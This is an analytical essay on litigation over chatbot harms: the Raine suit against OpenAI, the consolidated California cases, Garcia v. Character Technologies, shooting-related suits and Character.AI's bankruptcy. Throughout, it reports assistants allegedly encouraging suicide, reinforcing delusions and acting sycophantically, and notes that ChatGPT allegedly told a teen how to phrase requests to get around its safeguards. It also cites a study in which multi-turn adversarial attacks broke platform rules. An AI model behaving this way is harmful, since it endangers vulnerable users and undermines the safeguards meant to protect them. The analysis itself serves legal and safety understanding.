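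OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections. OpenAI added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context."

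Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. An assistant can refer someone to a crisis line in one reply and encourage suicide in the next, or behave well for months and badly at the end. A count of referrals also means little without the number of replies that called for one. The family's original complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, which would be about one referral for every dozen mentions, though this comparison is rough because one reply can mention suicide several times. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT replied safely in each month and what it said in the last few days.

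Raine is one of 12 California cases that San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) brought together on February 3, 2026, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. One judge now oversees pretrial preparation for all the cases, but each family still has to prove its own claim. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original request involve deaths, and two of those who died were minors, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes.

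The February order halted all challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, had about two dozen cases by July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1 there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court titled them "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases," but Schulman does not appear to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

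### Product or service

The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, under a rule called strict liability. Someone injured by a service normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service.

The leading decision on this point is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that product liability law doesn't cover services or intangible ideas. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected most of its arguments. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she held Character.AI to be a product so far as the claims arose from defects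 in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app." She accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. In 2002, for example, a court dismissed a claim that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a stabbing. But she drew the same distinction as a 2022 Florida decision, which treated the Lyft app as a product in a case about a crash because the claim concerned a defect in the app.

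The design theory works well for a missing age check, which is plainly part of the app, but it is harder to apply to a reply that encourages suicide. A company can call the reply expression because it consists of words. But those words result from training choices, such as how much weight to give users' approval, and a plaintiff can argue that these choices are the defect. Conway did not have to decide how far the theory applies to the replies themselves.

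In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, and on January 7, 2026, the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. The case therefore never reached a jury, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges can find that reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

In October 2023, ruling on a large group of cases over harm to young users, California judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms were not products but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. In March 2026, verdicts in California and New Mexico state courts held prominent social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). OpenAI could therefore convince a court that ChatGPT is not a product and still lose at trial on a negligence claim.

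Whether ChatGPT is a product also affects what evidence a jury may see. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a company's later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could probably show jurors how much better it scored on suicide and self-harm after OpenAI's October 2025 update. Federal courts exclude such evidence even when it is offered to prove a product defect, though a plaintiff may use it if the company denies that an improvement was feasible.

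Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide and let injured people sue in federal court. The bill, which has not become law, would let states give people stronger protection.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

A company may argue that federal law blocks the claim however the court classifies the assistant. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a forum from liability for a user's post. It does not cover information that the service created or developed, even in part.

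Section 230's protection seems a poor fit for ChatGPT, which composes its own replies. Vandana Joshi made this argument in her complaint in one of the Florida State University shooting suits, before OpenAI had raised the defense. OpenAI could respond that the model learned from text by other people and that the user chose the subject. That response is reasonable if the assistant merely displays a passage from a website, but much weaker if it writes a new message urging a particular person to act. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the Garcia case, so her ruling doesn't address the question, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether the protection covers chat assistants.

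The social media cases show how a claim can avoid Section 230 even when other people wrote the harmful material. The July 2024 *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) describes Section 230 as protecting companies from liability for "speaking or publishing third-party content" and notes that several negligence theories fall outside it. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that Judge Kuhl later allowed experts to testify about harm, as long as the plaintiffs did not try "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist." In January 2026, when Meta raised the defense again shortly before a trial, Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026) referred the company to an 89-page ruling she had already made.

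These rulings help chatbot plaintiffs less than they appear to. Kuhl could separate the platforms' features from the posts users saw, but in a case about an assistant, the harmful feature is often the text itself, which strengthens a free-speech defense under the First Amendment.

Character Technologies argued that courts had dismissed similar claims over music, films, television and video games. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, which left room for the defense to return with more evidence. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, summarizes the ruling as a finding that the output is not protected because it lacks human intention. That goes further than what Conway decided, though it could be argued in a later case.

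Free speech matters here even if a language model has no rights of its own. A novelist and a widow have an interest in discussing suicide with an assistant, and a company that faces damages for every bad reply may forbid the subject. But unlike a song, an assistant's reply is written for one person, responds to what that person has just disclosed, and changes if the person hesitates. Even human speech of that kind can lead to liability. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defense.

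Plaintiffs can reduce the problem by basing their case on company choices that don't depend on the message, such as the lack of an age check or a failure to send flagged chats to a human reviewer. A judge can then grant a remedy without deciding which opinions an assistant may express.

### Duties to users and to strangers

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must first show that the company owed a duty of care, which is usually the easier part for an injured user. California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others, and a company can foresee that some of its users will be suicidal. By August 2025, OpenAI had said publicly that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Adam Raine died before that statement, so his parents need other evidence of what the company knew. They allege that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, as it already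 did with requests for copyrighted material. Their original complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is true, the company had warning signs about Adam in particular.

A duty to strangers is much harder to establish. American law does not usually require anyone to control another adult or warn that person's victims. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as the one between therapist and patient in *Tarasoff*, but a chatbot company's relationship with its users is much more distant.

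The suits over the shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, test how far a duty to strangers extends. Joshi, who represents the estate of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people who died, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in May 2026. According to Rinkerman, she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman's delusions, helped convince him that violence could be necessary, gave him information he used in his planning, and had no adequate way to pass a dangerous conversation to a human.

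OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these suits. In one, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in a motion to dismiss three suits, the company argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. No decision on these motions appears to be public.

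The argument about warning is strong against a claim that OpenAI only failed to act, because nobody had a reason to call the police if no person or system at the company had noticed the danger. But Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT made the danger worse, and the law has always been more willing to impose a duty on someone who adds to a risk than on someone who fails to reduce it.

OpenAI's argument about factual information is sound, because if a company had to pay whenever a criminal used a true fact it supplied, encyclopedias and search engines would be at risk too. But the argument does not address the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion. The court can accept that allegation for now, though a jury would have to read the chats to decide whether ChatGPT mainly supplied information, as a reference book does, or acted more like an accomplice.

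Joshi also claims negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for handing a dangerous object to someone unfit to use it, such as lending a car to a drunk driver. She argues that OpenAI could have suspended the gunman's account but did not. This claim normally requires proof that the owner knew or should have known about the danger, so it faces the same difficulty as the claim about warning.

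The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have better evidence of knowledge, because OpenAI's reviewers had examined the shooter's account and banned it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families filed seven suits in San Francisco in April 2026, accusing the company of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT. But knowledge alone doesn't create a duty to strangers. The plaintiffs must still persuade the court that OpenAI was obliged to call the police, or that the chats made the attack more likely. The second argument avoids the hardest part of the first, and the chats journalists have described give it some support.

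### What makes a design defective or a warning inadequate

California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect in two ways. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test suits simple claims, such as that nobody expects a homework assistant to encourage suicide. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was practical. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits were greater than the dangers. This is a large advantage for plaintiffs, since the company has the test results.

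The request to coordinate the California cases lists five design features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, insistence on prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability. Sycophancy is the most convincing as a defect, because OpenAI withdrew an update for being too sycophantic and users lose little if an assistant flatters them less. Round-the-clock availability is less convincing, because almost every website has it and someone in distress at 3 a.m. may benefit from it. Memory can do harm by preserving a delusion or good by preserving a warning sign.

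In a negligence case, judges sometimes express the same comparison as a formula from a 1947 decision about a runaway barge:

B < P · L

Under this formula, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). Suppose a safeguard would prevent four deaths a year and cost $30 million a year, including the value of the legitimate conversations it would spoil. American regulators usually value a life saved at more than $10 million, so the benefit is over $40 million and the company should have adopted the safeguard. Juries rarely do this calculation, and companies have seldom measured how many deaths a safeguard would prevent. The formula is still a useful reminder that B includes wrongful refusals.

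Four of the first eight coordinated cases claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. The request for coordination cites a California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle because a language model has no criminal intent and nobody at OpenAI wrote the replies, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the company's own decisions met this standard.

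**Warnings.** A product can also be defective if its maker failed to warn about a danger. The plaintiff must show that a warning would have made a difference. Garcia alleged that if she had known the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app and sought other help for him. Conway found this sufficient, which suggests that companies may have to warn parents as well as children. At trial, however, the company could ask what Garcia already knew. Sewell's parents had tried to limit his use by confiscating his phone, but he found ways around that.

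The argument is weaker for an adult with a delusion. Allan Brooks, the man with the supposed mathematical discovery, is one of the coordinated plaintiffs, and his lawyers would do better to rely on the chatbot's design than on the lack of a notice.

### Proving that the conversation caused the harm

A plaintiff has to show that the harm would more likely than not (a probability above 50%) have been avoided without the defect. The harm must also be a foreseeable result of the defect, which lawyers call proximate cause. Courts once often treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. They are more willing to hold a defendant liable when suicide was the danger the defendant should have guarded against.

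OpenAI's evidence of earlier risk factors is relevant to causation but doesn't by itself defeat the claim. A company cannot escape liability just because its product injured someone unusually vulnerable. But the plaintiff must show that the product made a difference, which is harder when the earlier danger was more serious.

For a chat assistant, causation has two steps. A safer design must have produced different replies, and the different replies must have prevented the harm. If a is the probability of the first step and b the probability of the second once the first has occurred, the plaintiff needs:

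a · b > 0.5

If each step is 70% likely, the chance that both are true is 49%, just short of the standard. Jurors don't multiply probabilities like this, and they may find for a plaintiff who proves each step separately. But the calculation shows why a convincing test of the software isn't enough.

Testers can measure the first step quite well by loading the original conversation into the same version of the model, adding the safeguard that the plaintiff says was missing, and generating a reply many times. If the original system encourages self-harm in 40 of 100 attempts at a given point and the version with the safeguard does so in 2, the safeguard clearly matters there. Lu and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they replayed staged dialogues with activation capping. The method is weaker for later turns because once an earlier reply changes, the user might have written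 something else, and the rest of the transcript is no longer a reliable guide to what would have happened.

The second step depends on the person. The most informative evidence is a change in the user after particular replies, such as dropping the idea of telling a parent after the assistant discourages it. In Raine, the family would want to show such moments, while OpenAI would look for plans that Adam had made before he discussed them with ChatGPT. Psychiatrists can help interpret both, along with medical records and messages to friends.

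Studies of many users could add evidence about groups. If people who have long conversations with an assistant face R times the risk of otherwise similar people, the share of cases among them that the conversations caused is:

(R − 1) / R

The share is a third when R = 1.5 and two-thirds when R = 3. A plaintiff who relies on such studies alone therefore needs an R above 2, which some American courts use as a rule of thumb. No published study appears to give a reliable R for chat assistants. The logs Moore and colleagues analyzed from 19 people can't provide one because there was no comparison group. Simply comparing heavy and light users would also mislead, since people may turn to an assistant because they are already in crisis.

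A plaintiff with strong individual evidence doesn't need such a study. Someone who had no plan before a conversation and then acted on what the assistant suggested has a good case, even if most users come to no harm.

Since January 2026, a company that developed or modified an AI system cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm.

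### Why the complete logs matter

Each side in Raine says the other's quotations are misleading, and neither claim can be checked from excerpts alone. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal in November 2025. In December, the company said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

Even an accurate number can mislead when most of the text is missing. In one of the newest coordinated cases, a Lebanese father alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, to suicide in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. To interpret that count, a reader needs to know how long the sessions were and who introduced the words. The full transcripts would also show whether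 ChatGPT raised existential ideas without prompting, as the lawsuit alleges.

The chats alone don't explain why an assistant answered as it did or what the company knew. Lawyers and regulators should ask for several kinds of records:

| Record | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Both sides of every chat, with times | Whether the user's plans changed after particular replies |
| Model version, system prompt and stored memory | What influenced each reply, and whether testers can reproduce it |
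| Classifier scores and reviewers' notes | What the company knew about this user, and when |
| Release tests and safeguards the company rejected | Whether a safer design was practical |
| Medical records and messages to other people | What else was happening in the user's life |

Companies should preserve these records, including the exact version of the model, as soon as they learn of a death or serious injury. Otherwise a later update could make it impossible to replay the conversation fairly.

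OpenAI asked a federal court to keep all of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats secret, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the chats on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

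Corley also refused to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, even though the plaintiffs had requested its removal. The shooter had told ChatGPT that she was a minor with mental health problems, and the judge considered ChatGPT's replies to her a central issue. The ruling decides only what the public may read and leaves open who should win, but it weakens one of the legal reasons a company could give for withholding chats. The same question will probably arise in other cases.

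Public chat logs can reveal private facts about people who never used the assistant, and detailed accounts of a suicide can endanger vulnerable readers. A court can address both risks by giving the full logs to both sides and their experts and publishing a redacted version. It should not let each side choose its own excerpts instead.

### When the user got around the safeguards

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. Misuse can defeat a product claim, but in most states only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. For example, a carmaker has to plan for drivers who speed and crash, but not for someone who uses the car as a boat.

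By this standard, the fact that a user got around a chat assistant's safeguard is rarely a complete defense for its developer. Developers expect this to happen, since they test their models against persistent users before release. The defense is especially weak if an ordinary teenager in distress could defeat the safeguard. It is also especially weak if the assistant showed the user how, because a company can hardly call a method unforeseeable when its own product suggested it. The Raines allege that ChatGPT told Adam what kind of explanation would get it to answer.

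The defense becomes stronger the more effort and skill the user needed. If an expert spends weeks defeating several layers of protection that had resisted serious testing, a jury may decide that the design was reasonable and the user was responsible. Making companies liable even then would leave them little reason to improve safeguards that someone will always defeat, and would push them to refuse more legitimate requests.

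The terms of use help OpenAI less than it suggests. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, and sellers generally can't use a contract to escape strict liability for personal injury. The terms also don't bind a stranger who never agreed to them. They help show that OpenAI told users not to do certain things, but a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm also shows that the company expected some people to try it.

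Misuse that isn't a complete defense can still reduce the damages. In California, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and a plaintiff recovers the rest even if the user was mostly to blame. Florida has barred recovery since 2023 in most injury cases if the injured person was more than 50% at fault. With damages of $10 million, the result is:

| User's share of fault | California | Florida |
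|---|---|---|
| 40% | $6 million | $6 million |
| 60% | $4 million | Nothing |

Courts judge a child's conduct against that of a reasonable child of similar age and experience, so a jury should assign less fault to a 16-year-old than to an adult who did the same thing. It is also hard to blame a person for a suicidal act that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

Two lawsuits over the same deaths in Connecticut show that it matters who is suing. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and directed them at her. That case is now part of JCCP 5431. A separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, seeks damages on behalf of Soelberg's estate.

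OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Federal courts may defer to a similar state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg found "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter," as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death. The two cases can therefore proceed at the same time and could reach different results.

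Adams may never have used ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't blame her for getting around its safeguards or breaking its terms, but it can blame her son, Soelberg. California juries may assign him part of the fault, which would reduce what OpenAI owes for losses such as companionship but not for financial losses. (Under the new EU directive, his actions would not reduce her family's compensation.) Soelberg's estate has a harder case because it must persuade a jury that ChatGPT was responsible for what he did despite his own part in both deaths. Evidence that he was too ill to recognize his delusions would help the estate more than general proof that the assistant was unsafe.

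## Dividing duties between model developers and the platforms that build on them

OpenAI is both developer and platform for ChatGPT, so the families suing over it could easily identify whom to sue. Many other assistants involve a separate developer and platform, and there may also be a company between them that adapts the model for a purpose such as tutoring. If a safeguard fails late in a conversation, each company may know part of the reason, and each has an incentive to blame the others.

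### What each company can see and change

Contracts vary, and one company may fill two of the roles, but the usual division looks like this:

| | Developer | Company that adapts the model | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains and can retrain them | Can fine-tune them | Usually can't change them |
| Instructions | Trains the model to follow them | Writes the basic system prompt | Adds its own rules |
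| Filters | Can run them on its own servers | Can add more | Can choose among those on offer |
| Conversation logs | May see text briefly, without knowing who wrote it | Often sees whole conversations | Sees what its contract allows |
| Age data | Rarely has any | Has what the platform passes on | Has account or enrollment records |
| Product design | Has little influence | Builds memory, session limits and alerts | Decides who may use the assistant and who receives alerts |

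A model developer can scan messages that pass through its own servers, but it can't see the messages if a platform runs an open-weight model on the platform's own computers.

A developer can't test every rule that a platform will add. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on about 1,100 rules, taken from 300 sets that a language model wrote for businesses in 30 industries. The paper gives the example of a school whose assistant must not edit students' essays, which most assistants do readily. With the rules in the system prompt, the models broke them in at most 3.9% of replies to a single forbidden request. When an automated opponent adapted its approach over up to seven turns, the models broke between 25% and 84% of the rules.

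The higher figures count a rule as broken if any of five strategies succeeded, so the failure rate for a single conversation would be lower. The models, which include GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, are also old. A more durable finding is that an ordinary content filter flagged almost none of the violations, because editing an essay isn't harmful in itself. Therefore, only someone who knows the school's rules can test whether the assistant follows them.

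### A tutor that fails at the 60th turn

Suppose a school offers its students a homework tutor. An education company built it by fine-tuning another developer's model, and the school added some rules, including one to keep students motivated. A 15-year-old talks to the tutor all evening. Early on, it suggests seeing the school counselor about a personal problem. By the 60th turn, it agrees with the student that the counselor wouldn't understand.

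If duties follow knowledge and control, each task belongs to whoever can best recognize the danger and do something about it at a reasonable cost:

| Duty | Developer | Education company | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the bare model in long conversations | Repeats the tests on the finished tutor | Checks that alerts reach a trained adult |
| Monitoring | Looks for the same failure across its customers | Scans whole conversations | Responds to alerts about its students |
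| Repair | Retrains the model | Adds filters, limits sessions or restores an older version | Restricts the tutor or turns it off |
| Notice | Warns every customer about known weaknesses | Reports failures to the developer and all its schools | Warns students and parents |

The education company has the most to do because only it handles both the model and the finished product. The school should not have to run thousands of simulated conversations, but it knows its students' ages and can send an adult to find a student.

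Repair is cheapest for the developer if many customers share the fault. If a fix costs the developer D, and each of n customers would otherwise spend c on its own, the developer should make the repair when:

n · c > D

If a fix to the model costs $2 million and each customer's workaround costs $10,000, the fix costs less than the workarounds combined once there are more than 200 customers. But retraining may take months, so the education company has to limit the length of sessions in the meantime. The school and the education company are responsible for correcting any fault in the school's own rules.

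The principle works less well when knowledge is split. The developer may know that its model weakens after 50 turns but not that the user is 15, while the school knows the student's age but not the model's weakness. Neither knows enough to see the danger, so notice is the most important of the four duties. A company could also avoid a duty by keeping itself ignorant, for instance by agreeing never to look at its customers' logs. Such an agreement can have a good privacy reason, so the fair standard is what the company could have learned without reading everyone's chats, such as from its own tests.

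The hardest case is a failure that no single company caused. Suppose the education company replays the conversation up to the 60th turn 100 times in each of four configurations:

| Configuration | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2 |
| With fine-tuning only | 6 |
| With the school's rules only | 5 |
| With both | 30 |

Fine-tuning alone adds four harmful replies and the school's rules add three. If the effects just added up, the finished tutor would give nine harmful replies instead of 30, so the other 21 come from the combination. The education company should have tested that combination, since it could run both parts together. Knowledge and control alone don't determine how much of the damages it should pay.

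### Google's role in *Garcia*

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the main American ruling on an upstream supplier. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on language models at Google. Megan Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated there and that Google later helped keep the company running, partly by supplying computing power. Google said it had not designed or managed the app.

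In her May 2025 ruling, Judge Conway also refused to dismiss Google from the case. She accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, the language model inside the app. A company that sells a sound component normally isn't liable for what others build with it. It can be liable if the component is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in integrating the component into a defective product. Garcia had alleged that Google played such a role.

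Conway also allowed the claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. According to TJLP's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, she found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave significant help and actually knew of the product's dangers. This is close to the principle that duties follow knowledge and control, but the standard for knowledge is stricter, because showing that Google should have known of the dangers would not be enough.

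Ordinary developers can learn less from the ruling than its fame suggests, because Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close. In 2024 Google paid the company $2.7 billion in a deal that also brought both founders back to Google. A developer that sells access to thousands of businesses may know nothing about most of them. Its position would be closer to Google's if a customer reported suicides and the developer kept supplying the model without asking for changes. Because of the settlement, no court will decide in this case whether Google was liable. The case was dismissed in October 2026, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

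### Who counts as a provider under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns roles in advance. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for more than personal purposes. In the tutoring example, the developer is the provider of the model, the education company is the provider of the tutor, and the school is a deployer. If the school has a tutor built and offers it under its own name, the school is also a provider.

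A model's developer must give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limits. This is a legal version of the duty of notice. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The rules do not specifically require test results for each turn of a conversation, so a developer could describe its model's limits without revealing at what point the model becomes less likely to refuse.

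A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines put the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power spent on training the original. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token, so for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

original training: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

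one third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴

fine-tuning on 100 million tokens: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹

The education company would be at one 50,000th of the threshold. The threshold spares small firms the paperwork of a model developer, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Light fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and well-meant specialization may do the same, as the medical models' lower scores suggest. The education company remains responsible for the tutor as a system, but most of the act's heavier duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk.

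Roles can also change with use. If the school starts using the tutor to grade exams that affect students' progress, which is a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The education company must then give the school information and technical access, unless the company had clearly ruled out such uses.

### What usage policies demand of platforms

Developers also assign duties through their customer terms, which differ considerably. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires businesses to have a qualified professional review health advice before it reaches a consumer, and to disclose that AI was involved. It also requires organizations that serve minors to add safeguards such as age checks, filtering and monitoring. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids individual medical advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved, which leaves more room for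 interpretation. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API were the strictest, since they barred any use in clinical practice or in services likely to attract users under 18. Meta's policy for its Llama models requires businesses to tell users about known dangers, but Meta has little ability to check whether businesses that run Llama themselves comply.

A clinic can't have a doctor approve every message in a live chat, so it has to limit the assistant to tasks such as booking appointments. If the assistant answers a patient's question about a symptom, the clinic breaks Anthropic's rule. The four policies make platforms responsible for failures in long conversations but don't give them the information they need to prevent those failures. None specifies how many turns a platform should test or what failure rate is acceptable.

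### What contracts shift and insurers exclude

Standard contracts tend to shift the cost of an injury from the model developer to the platform that builds on the model. Under OpenAI's usual business terms, for example, customers agree to cover OpenAI's losses from claims about their own applications (an indemnity). OpenAI defends customers against claims that its service infringes intellectual property, and the terms cap damages between the two at a year's fees.

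Suppose the education company pays the developer $60,000 a year under such terms, and a jury awards an injured student $5 million, assigning 40% of the fault to the developer and 60% to the education company. If the indemnity applies, the developer can demand that the education company reimburse its $2 million share, so the education company may have to bear the full $5 million. If the developer breached the contract, the education company can normally recover no more than $60,000 from the developer.

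The student never signed the contract, so its terms don't bind them, and they can collect from the developer directly. An indemnity is also limited by what the smaller company can pay. The EU's new product liability rules forbid companies from limiting their liability to injured people by contract, and make the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product.

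The education company's insurance may not pay. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and the broadest one removes bodily injury from general liability coverage. A school should therefore ask for the vendor's actual policy and look for exclusions, because a certificate showing $5 million of coverage may be worth nothing in this case. A few specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures.

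### Who pays after Character.AI's bankruptcy

A promise to pay is worth little if the company that made it fails. Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and held its auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, its brand and its models, with a bid worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the technology, along with certain of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. As of December 5, the judge had not yet approved either sale, and a hearing was set for December 7 and 8.

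The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as the court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) explains. The buyers would get the technology without the old debts, and people with claims against Character.AI would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Injured users usually rank as unsecured creditors, who are paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. The two bids bring in at most $44.7 million in cash. Suppose lenders and costs take $25 million and unsecured claims total $200 million (both figures are invented):

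($44.7 million − $25 million) / $200 million ≈ 10%

A family with a valid claim for $5 million would then receive about $490,000. Liability insurance could add to this if the policy covers the injury.

Families who sued Character.AI early were in a better position. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company settled several injury and death cases earlier in the year for undisclosed sums. For anyone with an open claim, having a solvent co-defendant now matters most. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against the company but usually not those against others, so a plaintiff could still pursue Google or the founders. States can generally continue enforcement cases too, though they can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky sued Character.AI and both founders in January.

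People whose injuries appear after the bankruptcy have the weakest protection. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in 2010 that a claim can arise when a person is exposed to a product, even if the injury appears years later. Someone who formed a delusion in chats before the bankruptcy and comes to harm in 2027 might therefore have a claim only against a company with no assets left. A court would also have to consider whether that person had fair notice of the bankruptcy, which is doubtful for someone who didn't yet know of any injury. The buyer should be responsible for harm from its own operation of the app, but responsibility would be hard to divide if a conversation began before the sale and continued after it.

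### Who maintains the safeguards after the sale

The buyer is a new company. Dupré reports that its owners incorporated it on November 13 and that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, funds it. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney is hiring much of Character.AI's staff. The new owner may be unable to maintain the safeguards if the people who built them leave.

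Character.AI voluntarily banned open-ended chats for minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse such measures. Accounts of known minors will not pass to the new owner, but teenagers can still open new ones, and the exclusion misses minors who gave a false age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states think weak age checks probably led the company to classify many minors as adults.

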